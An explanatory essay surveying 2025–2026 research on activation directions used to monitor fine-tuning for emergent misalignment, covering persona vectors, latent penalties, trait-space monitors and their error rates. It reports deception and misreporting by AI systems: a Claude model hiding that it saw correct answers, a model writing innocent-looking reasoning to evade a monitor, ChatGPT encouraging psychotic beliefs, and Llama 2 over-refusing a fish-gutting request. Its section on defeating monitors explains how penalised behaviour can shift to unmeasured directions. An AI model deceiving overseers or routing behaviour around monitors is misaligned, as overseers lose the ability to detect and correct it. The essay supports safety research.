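Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated way to find directions that a monitor can track. A developer supplies a trait's name and description. The software then generates prompts that encourage the trait and prompts that discourage it, and subtracts the average activations for the second set from those for the first. The paper focuses on evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts) in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

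Researchers tested whether the vectors predict behaviour by writing system prompts that encouraged each trait to different degrees. Activation along the evil vector tended to rise before the model gave an evil answer, so a monitor could act before the user sees anything. This is a fairly easy test, because the prompts pushed the model towards the trait.

Predicting the effects of training data is harder. For each sample in a large collection of real conversations, the researchers estimated how far training on it would push the model along a trait's vector. They then trained models on samples with high estimates, samples with low estimates and random samples. Training on samples with high estimates produced more of the trait than training on random ones, and training on samples with low estimates usually produced less. This held even after a language model filtered out samples that openly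 showed the trait. Some samples with high estimates looked harmless, such as romantic role-play, which activated the sycophancy vector.

In one case, the effects of training also spread between domains. A model trained on mistaken answers to school maths problems became more evil, more sycophantic and more likely to make things up.

Anthropic's researchers tried two ways to prevent such changes. Steering against the vector after training worked, but it made the model less capable. Steering *towards* the bad trait during training, which they call preventative steering, also limited the change, with little or no loss of ability. Suppose the training data would move a model's projection on the evil vector from 0 to 2. If the researchers add 2 during training, the model can fit the data without changing its weights in that direction. When they stop adding it, the projection returns to 0.

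### Blocking directions during fine-tuning

In 2025, Helena Casademunt and colleagues proposed a related method called *concept ablation fine-tuning*, which ablates unwanted directions throughout fine-tuning. Moving an activation along one of these directions then doesn't affect how well the model fits the data, so training doesn't push activations that way.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, added a penalty instead. They searched a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B for SAE latents that could cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in a misaligned one, and chose 20. For a latent that harmful training strengthens, the penalty is

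max(0, z_new − z_original)²

where z is the latent's activity. A rise from 0.5 to 0.8 costs 0.09 and a fall costs nothing. For latents that harmful training weakens, the penalty applies to falls instead.

Ordinary training on bad financial advice made 40% of the model's answers to general questions misaligned. The strongest penalty reduced this to 2.8%, but 12% of answers became incoherent. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also applied a weaker penalty to the same 20 latents while training on other subjects, from bad legal advice to insecure code. Averaged over six of these subjects, misalignment fell by 93%, incoherence rose by less than three percentage points, and the models gave the bad answers they were trained to give only 4% less often. Penalising random latents was much less effective. This is strong evidence that training on quite different subjects changes models partly through the same few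 features, but it is not strong evidence that any of those features represents good versus bad in general.

With longer training, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties. Restoring the original model's activations at the blocked layer removed it again, and a new search found other latents there that could control it. Training had apparently brought the misalignment back through different latents in the same layer. A monitor that tracked only the original 20 latents could easily have missed this, because the penalty held them near their starting values.

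### Seven traits and one main axis

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test of a training monitor. In each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the team found a direction for each of seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. To find each direction, they contrasted five system prompts that encouraged the trait with five that discouraged it, combining each prompt with the same 30 questions. During fine-tuning, they ran the model on 115 neutral prompts every ten steps and recorded how far its average activation had moved along each direction.

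These seven numbers mostly changed together. One axis accounted for 78.6% of the variance across training runs, and along it harmlessness and helpfulness fell as power-seeking rose. The trait directions overlap, which could inflate that share, but the main axis still explained at least 67% after Nghiem and colleagues corrected for the overlap.

Harmless training also moved models along this direction, which otherwise looks like the shared axis from good to bad. In Llama and Gemma, training on correct maths solutions shifted the models in almost exactly the same direction as training on bad medical advice, and only the size of the shift differed. Size didn't always distinguish the two kinds of training either. Two Llama models moved equally far along the axis, but one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%.

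The good-versus-bad direction may partly measure distance from the usual assistant. Anthropic's *assistant axis* reports that the characters a model can play differ most in how much they resemble an assistant, with consultants and analysts at one end and ghosts and hermits at the other. Any fine-tuning might move a model some way from the assistant end. Measuring the cosine similarity between the two directions in the same model would test whether they overlap.

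### Misses, false alarms and AUROC

For each model, Nghiem and colleagues therefore trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate the rate of misaligned answers from all seven shifts. The monitor raised an alarm when the estimate exceeded 6%. They calibrated it on four datasets and tested it on 468 checkpoints from three others. The actual rate exceeded 6% in 217 of those checkpoints.

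They report the miss rate, the false alarm rate and the *AUROC* (or AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous checkpoint scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Suppose three dangerous checkpoints score 20, 9 and 5, and three safe ones score 7, 2 and 1. The dangerous checkpoint scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

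| What the monitor measures | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms on safe checkpoints | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Position on the main axis | 18.9% | 4.8% | 0.939 |
| "Evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Total size of the shift | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

A single direction carries a lot of information about misalignment, but it is a much worse alarm than the seven traits together. The choice of traits and the prediction method also matter. Seven unrelated directions, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints. A simple linear formula based on the original seven traits missed 16.6% and gave false alarms on 21.1% of safe checkpoints.

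The 468 checkpoints came from only 36 training runs, so they provide less evidence than 468 separate models would. The 12 runs that stayed safe all used lists of numbers with bad associations. This training moved the models very little, and they were easy to recognise as safe. A harder test paired reckless advice about extreme sports with sensible answers to the same questions. The sensible answers caused up to 72% as much drift as the reckless ones, but the monitor missed only 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and gave false alarms on 0.9% of safe ones.

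The monitor provides little advance warning. Across 24 dangerous runs, the alarm came before the misalignment rate exceeded 6% in four runs, at the same checkpoint in 16 and after it in four. The monitor's main benefit is lower cost, since developers can check activations often and run expensive behavioural tests only after an alarm. The results of *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) suggest that frequent checks are worthwhile. Models usually learned the narrow task before they became misaligned, so stopping early often avoided the misalignment and kept more than 90% of the performance on the task.

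A monitor also needs recalibration when the model or training method changes. When Nghiem and colleagues applied one to a held-out 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it missed every dangerous checkpoint, and recalibration reduced the miss rate to 16.4%. When they trained all of a model's weights instead of a small adapter, the monitor still ranked checkpoints well, with an AUROC above 0.9, but it missed over a fifth of the dangerous ones because the old threshold was in the wrong place. The monitor also failed on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began.

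### Drift without visible misbehaviour

A reading can reveal a change that ordinary tests miss. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) applied the code from the trait-space study to Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can reason before it answers. Kaplan fine-tuned the model on 6,000 medical answers and varied the share that was subtly harmful. He then tested whether it declined offers of resources or access that its task didn't require. The last two columns of the table show, in percentage points, how its rate of declining differed from that of a model trained only on correct answers.

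| Harmful share of training data | Power-seeking reading, as a share of its full shift | Change with reasoning off | Change with reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | −4.7 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 49% | −15.0 | −0.9 |
| 75% | 71% | −30.4 | −1.2 |
| 90% | 94% | −36.1 | −8.7 |
| 100% | 100% | −42.9 | −12.1 |

When 75% of the training data was harmful, the model seemed unchanged as long as it could reason first, but the reading along the direction had already made most of its full shift. Switching off the reasoning revealed the change in behaviour. The reasoning was about as well aligned as the answers, so it wasn't hiding bad intentions. Kaplan suggests that the training, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers directly.

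However, training on correct advice alone shifted the power-seeking reading about twice as much as adding harmful content shifted it further. This harmless training didn't make the model seek more resources, but with reasoning off, the model refused 31 percentage points fewer harmful requests than the original did. Some of the drift that looks like a false alarm might therefore reflect a real loss of safety. Developers can't tell from the reading alone which kind of change has occurred, so Kaplan recommends comparing it with the reading from a matched model trained on harmless data. That comparison is still imprecise, because repeating the same training with a different random seed changed some readings by about 20% of their full shift.

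### Borrowing a direction from another model

Developers could save work if a direction from one family of models also worked in another. Syed (2026) tested whether directions transfer in this way in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, using small models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral families. He fine-tuned each model on insecure code and subtracted its average activation before training from its average activation afterwards.

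Activations in different families have different numbers of dimensions, so Syed couldn't reuse a direction as it was. He ran the same prompts through both original models and fitted a matrix W that best predicted one model's activations from the other's:

X_target ≈ X_source W

Multiplying a direction from the source model by W gives the corresponding direction in the target.

Subtracting a model's own direction reduced misbehaviour in 21 to 51 of 115 answers. Random directions had much less effect in three of the four models, and the result for Gemma was borderline. Of the twelve directions mapped from one model family to another, six reduced misbehaviour in 13 to 46 answers. But in each of these six cases, a random direction of the same length achieved at least half the reduction, so disturbing the model in general probably caused much of the effect.

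Detection transferred somewhat better. Eleven of the twelve mapped directions distinguished the fine-tuned model from the original with 72% to 93% accuracy. But the estimates for the directions mapped into Gemma were so uncertain that they are almost meaningless.

These results are weak evidence about malice, because Syed counted an answer as misaligned if it contained code or insecure programming that the question hadn't called for. The direction may represent only a tendency to write code. A control model trained on secure code should help rule this out, but its measured effect was exactly zero. A zero effect is odd because Kaplan and Nghiem's team found that harmless training also moves activations, so it would be worth checking whether the control training worked.

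### How many alarms are real?

Even an accurate monitor mostly gives false alarms if bad runs are rare. Suppose 1 run in 100 goes bad, and a monitor detects 95% of bad runs but also raises an alarm on 5% of good ones. Out of 10,000 runs, 100 are bad and 9,900 are good:

real alarms = 0.95 × 100 = 95

false alarms = 0.05 × 9,900 = 495

share of alarms that are real = 95 / (95 + 495) = 16%

The trait-space monitor missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 2.0% of safe ones. At those rates, about 33% of alarms would be correct if 1% of checkpoints were dangerous. In the trait-space test, 98% of alarms were correct, but only because nearly half of the checkpoints were dangerous.

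Checking a run repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. If a monitor checks a good run 13 times and each check has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹³ = 49%. Checkpoints from the same run resemble each other, so the actual chance would be lower, but still above 5%.

A monitor can be useful even if most of its alarms are false. In the example, a developer who runs behavioural tests only after an alarm tests 590 runs instead of 10,000 and catches 95 of the 100 bad ones. The share of bad runs also depends on the model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models.

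### What could defeat a good–bad monitor

A monitor that tracks this direction could miss a change of character. Gemma's preference vector follows what the active character favours, so if the model took on a cruel character, cruelty might score high and fail to trigger an alarm set for low scores.

A monitor could also confuse unpleasant topics with bad conduct. An assistant that comforts a grieving user is behaving well, but the monitor could give it a bad reading because the conversation is sad. Monitors can avoid this problem during training by using fixed prompts, but not during use, when users choose the topics. *Emotion Probes*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests on its Claude Mythos Preview model, reports more positive readings when users asked about the model's circumstances than when they described their own distress. That difference isn't evidence that the model behaved better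 when asked about its circumstances.

Positive emotions may even accompany worse behaviour. In the same model, steering towards positive emotions increased destructive actions and steering towards negative ones reduced them, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, another summary. A monitor that treated a positive reading as safe would rate the more destructive behaviour as safer. If a model mixes moral value with other kinds of value, as some did in *Value Entanglement*, clumsy grammar might also lower the reading.

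The most serious problem arises if developers train a model to lower the monitor's reading. In the toy model, suppose cruelty lies along both (−0.8, −0.6) and a perpendicular direction that the monitor doesn't measure. Penalising the projection would shift cruelty onto the perpendicular direction, so the reading would improve while the behaviour stayed the same. The return of misalignment in *BLOCK-EM* is close to a real example, although its penalty was meant to prevent misalignment, not to lower a monitor's reading.

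Something similar has happened with monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Kaplan describes an experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues, who penalised a model whenever such a monitor caught it misbehaving. The model learned to write innocent-looking reasoning and kept misbehaving. Developers can reduce this risk by using the readings only to decide when to investigate. But if they repeatedly discard the runs that set off alarms and keep the rest, they still select for models that the monitor can't catch.

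### A monitor in a 2026 system card

At least one company already monitors activations during training. *Section 4b* summarizes the April 2026 *system card* for Claude Mythos Preview, the document in which Anthropic reports its tests of the model. According to this summary, Anthropic regularly sampled transcripts from the model's later training, tracked SAE features for reward hacking, deception, evaluation awareness and distress, and flagged transcripts in which these features were unusually active. This monitoring tracks several specific concepts rather than one general good–bad direction.

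The card shows why specific features can help. In one transcript, the model came across the correct answers to a task and tried to hide that it had seen them. Features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were active as it chose a confidence interval narrow enough to be impressive but wide enough to be believable. A general "bad" reading might also have risen, but investigators wouldn't have known from it what to look for.

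Researchers at Anthropic also built a direction for evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it is being tested. They took the average activations on prompts that announced a test and subtracted the average on prompts that didn't mention one, much as they would to build a persona vector. The direction was somewhat noisy and correlated only weakly with another method, which turns activations into written descriptions. So this way of finding directions doesn't guarantee a reliable monitor, even for a fairly concrete property.

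Anthropic treats optimising against its monitors as a risk, and its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) includes a section on "Goodharting" in its discussion of training monitoring. The term comes from Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target.

### Should anyone rely on a "goodness" direction?

On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares call emergent misalignment a positive but minor update. They expect it to make relatively weak AI systems more useful than they had thought, but give two reasons it doesn't help much with superintelligence.

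One concern is that the direction probably isn't real goodness. It may instead represent something that usually, but not always, accompanies goodness, such as agreement with social consensus. As evidence that models misjudge what people value, they cite Llama 2, which refused on ethical grounds to explain how to gut a fish. They think a superintelligence that pushed the world as far as possible along such a direction would produce a bad outcome. Their concern about consensus fits Woodruff's result that training on harmless but unpopular tastes made models misaligned.

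The best reply is that a monitor needs a much less accurate direction than a superintelligence would need as its goal. A thermometer helps doctors detect illness, even though lowering a patient's temperature as far as possible would be fatal. Similarly, a direction can help distinguish bad training runs from normal ones without defining what is good. I think this reply works for a monitor that only triggers an investigation. It fails if developers train the model to score well on the direction, because the model would then learn the direction's errors.

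Yudkowsky and Soares's other objection is that a model can have a concept of goodness without being motivated by it. Current models switch easily between characters, and may praise virtue in one conversation and act against it in another. For instance, ChatGPT says that people shouldn't encourage someone's psychotic beliefs, then encourages them itself. They argue that the important part is whatever determines which character the model plays, and that nobody knows how to make an AI reliably pursue one particular concept.

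Experiments partly answer this. Steering with the preference vector almost completely changed which tasks Gemma chose, and blocking 20 latents prevented most emergent misalignment in Llama, so models use such concepts rather than just storing them. But the preference vector worked for the villain as well as for the assistant, which supports the point about characters. It might be better to monitor which character is active, for example with the assistant axis. That would show when a model had left its usual character, but not why it had left or whether a more capable model would do so in an untested situation.
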